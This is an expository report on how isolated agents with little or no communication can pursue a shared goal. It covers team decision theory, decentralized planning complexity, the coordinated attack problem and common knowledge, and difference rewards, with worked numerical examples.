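# Giving isolated autonomous agents a common goal

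## The problem and the terms used to describe it

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, spacecraft or computer programs, that act in the same environment, each choosing its own actions from what it can observe. People build these systems when a job needs work in two places at once, when one controller could not compute a plan for everything, or when the job should survive the loss of any single machine. *A Taxonomy for Multi-Agent Robotics*, an early classification of robot teams by Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues, gives exploring an unknown planet and cleaning up toxic waste as examples. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, by Pynadath and Tambe (2011), adds orbiting spacecraft and software that helps organizations through a crisis.

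In many of these settings, the agents can barely communicate with each other or with whoever sent them. Early research on exploring robots assumed perfectly reliable communication. According to the survey *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025), this is nearly impossible in practice, and the main limits are range and bandwidth (how much data a channel can carry in a given time). The agents then share little besides a goal, which makes it difficult to coordinate their actions.

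### Three searchers, three sites

Suppose three searchers cannot communicate, and each must choose one of three sites, worth 10, 9 and 8. All three know these values, and a site counts once however many searchers go there. The team collects 27 if they each choose a different site, but 10 if they all choose the best one.

All three searchers are unselfish and know the goal, but they can still fail to spread out. A searcher who expects the other two at the best site should go to the site worth 9, and if all three reason this way, the team collects only 9. There are six ways to assign the searchers to different sites, and all six are worth 27. Since all six serve the goal equally well, the searchers need something besides the goal to settle on the same assignment.

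The example is a small case of a model from Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*. They concentrate on searchers who cannot coordinate beforehand and who therefore all follow the same rule, which may involve chance. If site $x$ is worth $f(x)$ and each of $k$ searchers picks it with probability $p(x)$, the site stays unvisited with probability $(1-p(x))^k$, and the team can expect

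$$\sum_x f(x)\left(1-(1-p(x))^k\right).$$

If three searchers choose uniformly at random, each site stays unvisited with probability $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, and the expected total is 19. Favoring the richer sites (with probabilities of about 37, 33.5 and 29.5 percent) raises this to roughly 19.05, and no other common rule does better. Choosing at random therefore recovers a good part of the loss, but the expected total is still about 8 less than the team could have collected if the searchers had talked once before leaving.

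*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses "miscoordination" for cases in which agents have identical preferences over outcomes but still fail to align their behaviour. It includes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. The experimenters trained one copy further on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on a rule, which they describe as Indian, of pulling to the left. Without this extra training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes; with it, they failed in 31. The training nearly guaranteed this result, since each model did what it had been taught, and for the same reason a more skilful pair of specialists would have done no better. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) had already treated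 coordination as a separate problem for agents that share one utility function (a numerical scale of how good each outcome is). As remedies, it discusses having designers impose conventions or having the agents learn them.

### Objectives, teams and orders

The common objective is the outcome, or measure of outcomes, that the agents are meant to achieve jointly. For the searchers, it is the total value of the sites that at least one of them visits. A local objective is what a single agent's designer or commander has it maximize, computed from what that agent can observe. "Go to the most valuable site" is a bad local objective because three agents who each fulfil it perfectly collect only 10 between them. Game theorists measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst stable outcome with the best achievable one. Collet and Korman divide the best value by the worst,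 so their figures start at 1 and rise as the loss grows. The ratio used here is the worst divided by the best, so 1 is perfect and lower figures are worse.

In this report, a team is a set of agents that share one payoff but hold different information and control different actions. The idea goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak, whom *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) credits with founding team decision theory. Pynadath and Tambe similarly require only that team members have a common goal and no private ones. Other theories of teamwork also require joint commitments or mutual beliefs. Pynadath and Tambe treat these as ways to improve performance, and their value can be calculated case by case.

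The information structure specifies what each agent knows when it must act. Each searcher might know the value of every site, or only of the nearest one. In the second case, the three could work out the value of every site by pooling their observations, but they cannot do this while they are apart. *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (2023) defines an information structure as classical if every agent knows all the information that was available to the agents who acted before it. Any other structure is non-classical, and isolated agents nearly always have a non-classical one.

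An isolated agent is one that cannot exchange messages with its commander or its fellow agents for some or all of a mission. An order is a message from the legitimate commander that sets, changes or cancels the common objective. A forged message is therefore not an order, even if the agent that receives it cannot tell that it is forged.

Command and control, originally a military phrase, is the arrangement of who may decide what, who may give orders to whom, and how information reaches them. NIST's *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the American armed forces' definition, which is the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over forces in the accomplishment of a mission. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* distinguishes command, the authority to assign missions, from control, a form of communication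 that conveys the commander's decisions and intent. In this technical sense, an isolated agent can remain under command while out of control. The definition used here is closer to that in *C2 Approaches*, a paper that describes arrangements along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction and the distribution of information. *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* applies the same dimensions, which also underlie a NATO model, to operations with poor communications. When interaction and the distribution of information are restricted, a commander can still arrange decision rights in advance. Mission command does this by giving subordinates a purpose and letting them choose the means.

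### Degrees of isolation

Agents with no contact exchange no messages after they separate, though they may still notice each other. Dudek and colleagues point out that robots can communicate indirectly through their presence, absence or behaviour, as many animals seem to. This is not enough for some tasks. Their example is turning two distant keys at the same time, which two robots can do only if they synchronized their clocks beforehand or can signal when the moment comes. A large number of robots can also share a search without contact, but nobody can direct them to the unsearched parts, so success becomes a matter of probability, which Dudek and colleagues consider unacceptable when the search is for a lost child.

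Occasional contact means agents come within reach of each other now and then, by chance or by arrangement. *CoCoPlan* (2026), a paper on planning for robot teams, distinguishes schemes in which robots meet in pairs from those in which the whole team periodically reconnects. Between meetings, every agent acts on old information. McLurkin (2008), in a doctoral thesis on multi-robot systems, concluded that infrequent communication makes most distributed algorithms (procedures that many machines carry out jointly) less accurate and makes some fail completely.

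Agents may also be limited to contact with neighbours, so that each can talk only to those close by. According to Dudek and colleagues, this limit matters in practice if the robots are ever farther apart during the task than their radios reach.

A narrow or unreliable channel may reach every agent, but it carries few messages, or it delays, garbles or drops them. *Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses robot soccer as its test case, where players reassign tasks among themselves over a narrow channel and communication sometimes fails. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents with such channels must judge which facts are worth sending. To do this, they have to guess what the others already know.

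A single mission can pass through several of these conditions. *MoRoCo* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for robot teams because they typically assume communication is either intermittent or constant throughout.

Four terms from the mathematics of networks help describe the problem. A node is an agent or a station, such as the commander's base. A link joins two nodes that can exchange messages directly, and such nodes are neighbours. A network is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of nodes. Spare links help a network stay connected when a robot fails. Dudek and colleagues warn against tree-shaped networks, in which only one chain joins any two nodes, because if one robot fails, the robots on either side of it are cut off from each other.

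Links also come and go as agents move, so the order of meetings affects which agents information can reach. If A meets B and B later meets C, information from A can reach C even though the three were never connected at the same time. It cannot reach C through these meetings if B meets C before meeting A.

### Five ways a goal can reach an agent

- A protocol agreed beforehand consists of rules that the agents fix while they can still communicate, for instance that searcher 1 takes the richest site, searcher 2 the next and searcher 3 the last.
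- A designed local objective gives each agent a payoff of its own which, when every agent pursues it, also serves the team, such as Collet and Korman's rule that a site rewards its visitor only if nobody else went there.
- An order can travel from agent to agent, so that the commander needs to reach only one of them.
- An agent can infer the goal, or its own share of the work, from what others do, as when a searcher sees tracks leading to the best site and goes elsewhere.
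- A choice can stand out to everyone, so that each agent picks it because it expects the others to pick it too.

These are not interchangeable. A choice that stands out helps when agents must do the same thing, such as meet in one place, but it does harm among the three sites, where the richest one stands out. Collet and Korman's rule gives identical searchers 19.05, the same as the best common lottery. The numbered protocol yields the full 27, but it depends on all three searchers being alive and on the values being unchanged since departure.

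### What can go wrong

Suppose the three searchers have agreed on the numbered protocol and set off. The commander then learns that the richest site is empty and sends a new order. If a link fails, the searcher who should receive the order hears nothing and can't tell whether the link is broken or the commander sent nothing. The commander also can't tell, when no acknowledgement comes back, whether the order or the reply was lost.

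The team can also lose an agent. If searcher 1 breaks down on the way, the other two carry on as agreed and collect 17. If they knew, one of them could move to the richest site and raise the total to 19.

False and outdated orders call for different defences. Proof of origin, such as a digital signature, protects against false orders, which an impostor sends in the commander's name. It does not protect against a genuine order that arrives after the one that replaced it, because the outdated order also has a valid signature.

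A disloyal member is harder to deal with than a lost one because it keeps sending messages. It can tell one neighbour that it will take the richest site and tell another that it will take the poorest. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine agent" for a member that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying in this way.

Finally, an outsider may learn the mission by listening in or by capturing an agent. The remedies for the other dangers make this one worse. A searcher who knows the whole plan can fill in for a lost colleague, but can also reveal all of it to an outsider.

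### What each kind of evidence can establish

Pynadath and Tambe prove that computing the best plan for a team is, in general, a harder problem when the agents cannot communicate than when they can communicate freely. Their model assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error, and that all agents share the same correct description of their situation and know that they share it. The proof covers every case that meets these assumptions, including untested ones, but it does not cover real radios that drop messages. It also does not establish how badly a simple, imperfect plan would perform.

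Pynadath and Tambe ran existing teamwork methods in a simulated example domain. They found that one method, whose inventor had reported that it wasted less effort than its rivals, did have benefits under many settings, but the rivals could do better under others. Simulation makes it easy to vary such conditions and repeat each one many times, but the programmer chooses what the simulated world contains, so a problem the programmer leaves out cannot show up in the results.

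In a controlled experiment, the agents are real (people, robots or language models) and the experimenter changes one condition while holding the others fixed. The driving test with GPT-3.5 counts as one, although the traffic was simulated, because the models being tested made the decisions. Such an experiment can show that the change caused a difference in that set-up. The driving test covered only forty scenes and two models, so it is weak evidence for any broader conclusion.

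Field trials expose a system to weather, terrain, worn parts and opponents that no experimenter selected. They can show whether a system worked under those conditions. They are expensive, so few are run, and they rarely compare a mission with the same mission run another way. A single failure in use is also hard to interpret. A team program called STEAM once behaved suboptimally in a real-world application, and this was originally reported as an anomaly. Pynadath and Tambe reproduced the behavior in their model and traced it to STEAM's general tendency to communicate more than necessary, across a significant range of conditions.

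The four kinds of evidence are not equally plentiful. *Review of Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2018), which rated coordination methods partly by their demonstrated maturity, noted that complex distributed algorithms were entering field use slowly. So proofs and simulations of the more complex methods have tended to come long before any outdoor test.

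## Proofs about agents that share a goal but not their information

Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955) is one of the early papers in team theory. Radner (2018) places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and the theory of games. In his definition, the members of a team share both interests and beliefs. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, points out that employees of a real organization may not share its objective. The proofs below assume a shared objective and deal only with the division of information.

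### Decision rules chosen in advance

*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* sets out the standard model of a team that acts once. Chance determines a state of the world, $\xi$. Agent $i$ does not see all of $\xi$, only an observation $y_i = \eta_i(\xi)$, and it acts according to a decision rule $\gamma_i$, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The members choose their rules together, before anyone has observed anything, so as to maximize the expected common payoff

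$$E\big[R(\xi, \gamma_1(y_1), \ldots, \gamma_N(y_N))\big].$$

A set of such rules is a pre-agreed protocol. In Groves's version, the rules also cover what to observe and which messages to send.

Suppose a target is on the left or the right with equal probability. Two agents score 1 if both go to the target and 0 otherwise. Each has a signal that points to the target 80 percent of the time, and the two signals err independently. If each agent follows its own signal, both reach the target with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

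An agent has only four possible rules here: follow the signal, go against it, always go left, or always go right. That makes sixteen pairs of rules, and none of the other fifteen scores more than 0.5. Choosing a pair at random does not help either, since the expected score is an average of the pairs' scores.

If the agents can talk before they move, they pool their signals. The signals agree 68 percent of the time, and the agents go where both point, which is correct 64 percent of the time overall. In the other 32 percent, the signals cancel out, so the agents go together to either place and are correct half the time. The total is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$, which is 0.16 higher than without communication.

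However, 0.80 is also the accuracy of a single signal, so pooling has not made the agents better at finding the target. The whole gain comes from both agents going to the same place. One message is therefore enough, with agent 1 reporting its signal and both agents following it. If that message fails to arrive 10 percent of the time, agent 2 can fall back on its own signal, and the team still scores $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.784$. Agent 1 does not need to know whether the message arrived, because it follows its own signal either way.

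The example also shows that improving a plan one agent at a time can miss a better plan. Suppose both agents have agreed always to go left, which scores 0.5. If one of them switches to following its signal, the score falls to 0.4, because both now succeed only when the target is on the left and that agent's signal is correct. Neither can improve the plan alone, although changing both rules together would raise the score to 0.64. Team theorists call such a plan person-by-person optimal. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that the best plan for a team always has this property, but that searching person by person does not, in general, find it.

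There are two other approaches. A designer can compare complete sets of rules before the mission, as in the count of sixteen pairs. Alternatively, an analyst can imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the agents know and gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule for turning its private observations into actions. The second approach works well when the agents keep receiving common information. If they have no contact after departure and observe nothing in common, the coordinator learns nothing new and has to issue every prescription at the start.

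### When an action is also a message

*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts a theorem Radner proved about static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes. If every random quantity follows a normal distribution and the loss is quadratic (it grows with the square of the error), such a team has optimal rules that are linear. In the simplest case, each agent multiplies its observation by a fixed number and acts on the result.

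In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that linear rules can fail once that condition no longer holds, even with only two controllers and two steps. The system starts in a random state $x_0$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Controller 1 sees $x_0$ exactly and adds $u_1$, which produces $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. Controller 2 sees only a noisy reading, $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is normal noise with variance 1. It subtracts $u_2$, which leaves $x_2 = x_1 - u_2$. Together they try to minimize

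$$E\big[k^2 u_1^2 + x_2^2\big].$$

Controller 1 thus knows the state but is penalized for changing it, while controller 2 can act without penalty but cannot see the state clearly. The entire cost comes from this separation of information. If controller 2 could also see $x_0$, controller 1 would do nothing and controller 2 would subtract $x_0$, making the cost zero.

With $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$, if controller 1 does nothing, controller 2 does best to subtract $25/26$ of its reading, for an expected cost of $25/26$, or about 0.96. No other pair of linear rules does appreciably better. If controller 1 instead moves every positive state to $+5$ and every negative state to $-5$, this costs about 0.40 on average. Controller 2 then gets a reading near one of two values ten units apart, and the noise makes it mistake one for the other less than once in a million times. It subtracts 5 or $-5$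 accordingly and leaves almost no error, so the total cost is also about 0.40.

Controller 1 sometimes moves the state away from zero, for instance from 1 to 5, because its actions inform controller 2 about the state as well as control the system. A linear rule conveys the state poorly because it stretches or shrinks all states by the same factor. If it shrinks them, the noise hides the differences between them, and if it leaves them spread out, controller 2 still has to guess among a continuous range of values. The step rule replaces that range with two values that are easy to tell apart.

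Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists and that it is not linear, but nobody has found it. Researchers have used numerical search to find rules that perform much better than the two-value one, and they published further improvements as late as 2017. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that a version with discrete values belongs to a class of problems for which no efficient general method is known.

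This means that isolated agents can plan to communicate through their environment even without a radio, but they have to agree on the code beforehand. If controller 2 expected linear behaviour, it would scale down a reading near 5 instead of recognizing it as one of two signals.

### A model for missions with many steps

Most missions involve a series of observations and actions. The standard model for them is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends on the current state and actions, not on the earlier history. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for two agents by:

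- a finite set $S$ of states, with a known starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, $A_1$ and $A_2$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ for the next state $s'$, given the current state and both actions;
- a common reward $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$;
- a set of possible observations for each agent, $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$;
- probabilities $O(o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2, s')$ for what the agents observe;
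- a horizon $T$, the number of steps.

A local policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations that one agent might have made. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent, and the problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate this problem with two rovers that must meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and a rover that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. Each rover must base every move only on the positions it has occupied so far.

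If the agents' observations together always identify the state, the model is a decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. The rovers' problem is a Dec-MDP if the state consists only of their two positions. Each rover observes only its own position, so identifying the state requires both rovers' observations.

The number of plans grows extremely fast with the length of the mission. Suppose two agents each have two actions and can make two different observations at each step. In a three-step mission, a policy specifies an action for each of seven histories, so there are $2^7 = 128$ policies for each agent and 16,384 pairs. With five steps there are over four quintillion pairs, and with ten steps the number of pairs has 616 digits.

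### How hard it is to find the best plan

A large number of plans does not by itself make a problem hard, since a clever method might avoid checking most of them. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can do this efficiently in every case. They considered the yes-or-no question of whether some joint policy achieves at least a given expected reward, for two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. This question is NEXP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest questions whose answer a machine could verify in exponential time if it were allowed to guess the plan. (Exponential time is time that can double, or worse, whenever the description of the problem grows by a fixed amount.)

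By comparison, the question is P-complete for a single controller that sees the whole state, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a single controller with partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time method exists for the team's problem. Most of them also believe that some problems in NEXP can't be solved in exponential time, and if so, the worst cases of the team's problem take more than exponential time. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) states that solving the problem in practice may take double exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

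The proof by Bernstein and colleagues starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, which is to cover an enormous board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. They turn this puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns one random location on the board and must name the tile that belongs there. The team loses reward if the answers contradict each other, for example if the locations are adjacent and the tiles do not match. Since neither agent knows which location the other received, they can avoid every loss only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board. A method for finding the best joint policy would therefore also solve the puzzle. A single controller that saw both locations could choose two matching tiles without working out the rest of the board.

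The result also holds for Dec-MDPs, where the agents would know the exact state if they pooled their observations. Dividing the information among the agents is therefore enough to make planning this hard, even without poor sensors. This agrees with Pynadath and Tambe's proof that planning without communication is generally harder than planning with free communication.

These results describe worst cases, and a particular mission may have a structure that makes it easier. A team may also accept a plan that is good but not optimal. However, according to Goldman and Zilberstein, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that computing even an approximately optimal plan is NEXP-hard. Researchers therefore often use methods that improve a plan in small steps and stop when no such step helps, as in the example where both agents always go left. Others have agents learn their policies by trial and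 error.

Regular contact makes planning easier only if it is frequent. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for agents that share what they know about the state every $K$ steps. The number of situations the method must consider grows double exponentially with $K$. A team that reconnects every step or two may be able to plan this way, but one that spends a long time out of contact faces nearly the full difficulty of planning without contact.

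### Easier cases

A definite goal, such as "meet at the lander", does not by itself make planning easier than an arbitrary reward function does. Goldman and Zilberstein call a Dec-MDP goal-oriented if every action has a cost and the team receives an additional reward only for being in a goal state at the end. They proved that deciding such problems is still NEXP-complete.

Independence between the agents helps. Transitions are independent if one agent's actions do not affect how the other agent's part of the world changes, and observations are independent if those actions do not affect what the other agent sees. The rovers' problem satisfies both conditions unless the rovers can push the same obstacle from opposite sides or one rover's flashlight changes what the other sees.

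With both kinds of independence, a rover in a Dec-MDP can choose its next move from its present position and the time, without remembering its path. This makes the policies much shorter. The problem is then NP-complete. Anyone can check a given plan in polynomial time, but no fast method is known for finding the best one in every case.

A single goal helps when the agents are also independent. If there is one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each rover can ignore the other and plan its own quickest route. The local objective of reaching the lander as soon as possible then serves the common goal perfectly.

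The difficulty returns when there are several possible meeting places. A rover that makes slow progress towards the lander may end up closer to another site and have reason to switch, but the other rover cannot know this. Goldman and Zilberstein give a condition under which neither rover could gain by switching, whatever happens on the way. If it holds, the rovers can compute the best routes for each meeting place separately and choose the place with the highest expected value before they set out.

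| Conditions | Difficulty of the best joint plan, as classified by Goldman and Zilberstein |
|---|---|
| General Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| Goal-oriented, with no other restriction | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| The same, with several goals and no benefit from switching | P-complete |
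| Independent observations and free messages that reveal the whole state | P-complete |

The easier cases leave out much of what makes teamwork useful. Agents that cannot affect each other's surroundings cannot lift an object together or leave tracks for each other. They also cannot use Witsenhausen's trick, because it depends on one controller changing what the other sees, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. Goldman and Zilberstein also describe coordinating through something that no agent controls: if both rovers see the same weather, they can agree to meet at one place when the sun is shining and at another when it is not.

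Their analysis lets agents share everything while they plan and restricts contact only once the mission starts. It also penalizes messages, which can take up bandwidth or reveal information to competitors. Later algorithms use such a penalty to decide when an agent should communicate.

### Two generals and a messenger

So far the agents have tried to do as well as possible on average. Some tasks, though, seem to require certainty that nobody acts alone. The classic example is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978 and Halpern and Moses analysed in detail in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990).

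Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which arrives. A now knows that B received the plan, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B realizes that A would not attack without it. A therefore confirms the acknowledgement. The confirmation arrives, but A cannot tell that it did. Each reply resolves the other general's doubt but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived, even though every message gets through.

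Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It cannot be zero, because with no messages general B does not know that there is a plan. So there is a last message, and the general who sends it attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must also attack whether or not it arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no smaller number is enough.

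The agents lack common knowledge. Halpern and Moses write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows the fact $\varphi$", $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$", and so on. The fact $\varphi$ is common knowledge if $E^k\varphi$ holds for every $k$.

The difference between these levels can matter even in small groups. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but for all Alice knows, Bob sees no mud at all. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they can prove that they are. Both answer no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have answered yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way. Both children already knew what their father announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge, and neither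 could have worked out the answer without it.

The generals need every level of knowledge, while the children need only a limited number. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge between them. They also prove that if messages can always fail to arrive, no fact can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. Together, these results imply that if a protocol never sends one general into battle alone, neither general ever attacks under it.

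This depends on the generals having no initial plan to attack, an assumption that *A computer scientist looks at game theory* also points out. If they had agreed before separating to attack at dawn, they would need no messenger. Agents can have common knowledge of whatever their designers put into all of them before departure. If they share a perfect clock, the time is also common knowledge, so they can follow a timetable without communicating. The theorem limits how they can act on information that arrives after they separate. For example, a commander who learns at midnight that the attack should not take place cannot cancel it over an unreliable link and be certain that both generals will stay in camp.

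### Deadlines and weaker agreement

Guaranteeing that every message arrives by a deadline can remove the generals' problem, but it does not always do so. In an example from Halpern and Moses, a message from machine R2 reaches machine D2 either at once or after $\varepsilon$ seconds, and both machines know this. R2 sends a message without a timestamp. After $\varepsilon$ seconds, R2 knows that D2 has it. But D2 does not know when R2 sent it, so D2 must wait before it knows that R2 knows, and R2 must allow for that wait too. Each additional level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds, and there are infinitely many levels, so the machines never get through them all.

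The remedy is to write the sending time on the message and give both machines the same clock. Exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds after that time, it becomes common knowledge that the message was sent, and the machines can act together. An order to isolated agents could work the same way if it named a time to act by which every agent would have received it.

Real clocks never agree perfectly, and there is always some uncertainty about when a message arrives. Halpern and Moses prove that with such imprecision, however small, no new fact can ever become common knowledge in the strict sense. Yet real computers coordinate all the time, because few tasks require them to act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses define three weaker states that are enough for most purposes:

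- With $\varepsilon$-common knowledge, all the agents come to know a fact within $\varepsilon$ seconds of one another, which allows them to act within the same short interval.
- With eventual common knowledge, every agent comes to know the fact and to know that the others will, but without any time limit.
- With timestamped common knowledge, each agent reaches this state when its own clock shows an agreed time, whether or not the clocks match.

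A team's communication links determine which of these it can reach. The agents can attain $\varepsilon$-common knowledge if every message arrives within a fixed interval, but only eventual common knowledge if delivery is guaranteed with no limit on delay. In the second case, the team can adopt a new objective but cannot set a time by which everyone is sure to have adopted it.

These weaker states, which give up simultaneity, help the generals when messages are only delayed, but not when messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that in that case, unless a protocol has neither general ever attack, it cannot guarantee even that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

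### Accepting a chance of failure

Lost messages are much less of an obstacle if the generals will accept a small risk. Suppose each messenger independently has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. General A sends three messengers with the same message and attacks at dawn whether or not they arrive. General B attacks if at least one arrives. A attacks alone only if all three get lost, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

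Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. If a joint victory is worth 1, staying in camp 0, and a lone attack $-c$, then the plan with one messenger has an expected value of $0.9 - 0.1c$, which is better than staying in camp as long as $c$ is less than 9. With three messengers, $c$ only has to be less than 999. A team that maximizes its expected payoff, as in Marschak and Radner's theory, can therefore attack when generals who insist on certainty would wait forever.

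But the calculation assumes that messengers get lost by chance, and an enemy who controls the valley can capture all three. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines a method George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised for this case. The generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, $R$, and the enemy decides which messages get through. Before the first round, one general secretly picks a random number between 1 and $R$, called the key, and includes it in the messages. Each general also tracks an information level, which counts how far the chain of "I know that you know" has progressed. At the end, a general attacks if that level is at least as high as the key.

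The method works because the generals' levels never differ by more than one. Suppose there are ten rounds and the enemy cuts the link when A has reached level 4 and B level 5. If the key is 4 or lower, both attack. If it is 6 or higher, both stay in camp. B attacks alone only if the key is exactly 5, which has a probability of one in ten. The enemy can choose when to cut the link but cannot time the cut to match the key without knowing it. With $R$ rounds, the probability that the generals disagree is at most $1/R$. This protection depends on secrecy, because an enemy who could read the messages would learn the key and could cause a disagreement every time.

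Varghese and Lynch also proved that no method can bring the risk below $1/(R+1)$ if it must ensure that nobody attacks when either general opposes attacking from the start, and that both attack when both are in favour and every message arrives. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this lower bound to match the risk of the existing method, so the risk cannot be reduced further. The generals therefore need a thousand rounds to limit the risk of a lone attack to one in a thousand against an enemy who chooses which messages to stop, whereas three messengers were enough when messages were lost by chance.

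## Proofs about local objectives that serve the common one

The plans in the previous section specify before departure what each agent will do after every observation. A designer can instead give each agent a local objective and let it choose its own actions. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) mentions Blackjack, a program of the American defense research agency DARPA that calls for this approach. Its satellites are supposed to make decisions among themselves because contact with the ground is slow and unreliable.

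Telling each agent to keep its own costs down can make everyone worse off. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with six travellers and two routes between the same towns. Each route has one road that costs every user $10x$ when $x$ travellers take it, and one that costs $50 + x$. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's cost is $30 + 53 = 83$. A new road, costing $10 + x$, is then added to connect the two routes halfway, so that a traveller can take both $10x$ roads and avoid both $50 + x$ roads. The first traveller to switch has a cost of $30 + 11 + 40 = 81$, which is 2 less than before, but the switch raises the combined cost of the other five by 28. Others have reason to follow until two travellers are on each of the three paths, when everyone's cost is 92.

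The travellers' costs add up to the total cost, so it is not enough for the local objectives to add up to the common one. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports that some systems quickly reach the lowest common value even when they meet another plausible requirement, that any change which benefits every agent must also raise the common value. Agents change their own actions whenever they gain, whether or not the others benefit, so the designer has to control what happens when a single agent changes.

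### The marginal contribution

Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" if, whenever one agent alone changes what it does, its own payoff rises exactly when the common value rises. Giving every agent the whole common value as its payoff achieves this. So does giving each agent its marginal contribution, which is the common value with the agent minus the value without it. If $G(a)$ is the common value of the joint choice $a$, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the choices of everyone except agent $i$, the marginal contribution is

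$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(a_{-i}).$$

Researchers often call this a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer call it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles asking how the world would have turned out if the agent had never existed.

This works because agent $i$'s own action does not appear in $G(a_{-i})$. When the agent changes its action, only the first term changes, so its payoff rises or falls by exactly as much as the common value does. Game theorists call this a potential game, meaning that a single function, here $G$, tracks every agent's gains from changing its action alone.

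At the best joint choice, no change can raise $G$, so no agent can gain by changing alone. An outcome with this second property is called a Nash equilibrium, or here a stable outcome, so the best joint choice is always stable. If the agents change one at a time, and only when they gain, $G$ rises at every step. If there are finitely many joint choices, the agents must eventually stop.

In the road example, a traveller with this payoff would count the rise of 26 in everybody's total cost from taking the new road, rather than their own saving of 2. All six would stay on their original routes, each at a cost of 83.

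In the three-site example, a searcher's marginal contribution is the value of its site if it is alone there and zero otherwise, which is also its reward under Collet and Korman's rule. That rule yielded only 19.05 when identical searchers had to choose without seeing each other. If they can see each other's choices and take turns changing them, two searchers at the same site both get nothing, so one of them will move to an empty site. Every stable outcome is then worth the full 27. If the searcher at the richest site breaks down and the others notice, they have reason to move, without a new order, until they occupy the sites worth 10 and 9.

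### What an agent must know to compute it

A searcher can work out its marginal contribution from the value of its site and whether anyone else is there. In most missions this is harder because an action can affect other agents later. Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's effect set as everything whose later state would change if the agent acted differently at a given moment. To compute the agent's payoff, they take the record of what happened, set everything in the effect set to zero, and subtract the common value of this altered record from the actual value. They do not need to predict what the other agents would have done in the agent's absence, which would require a model of the whole system.

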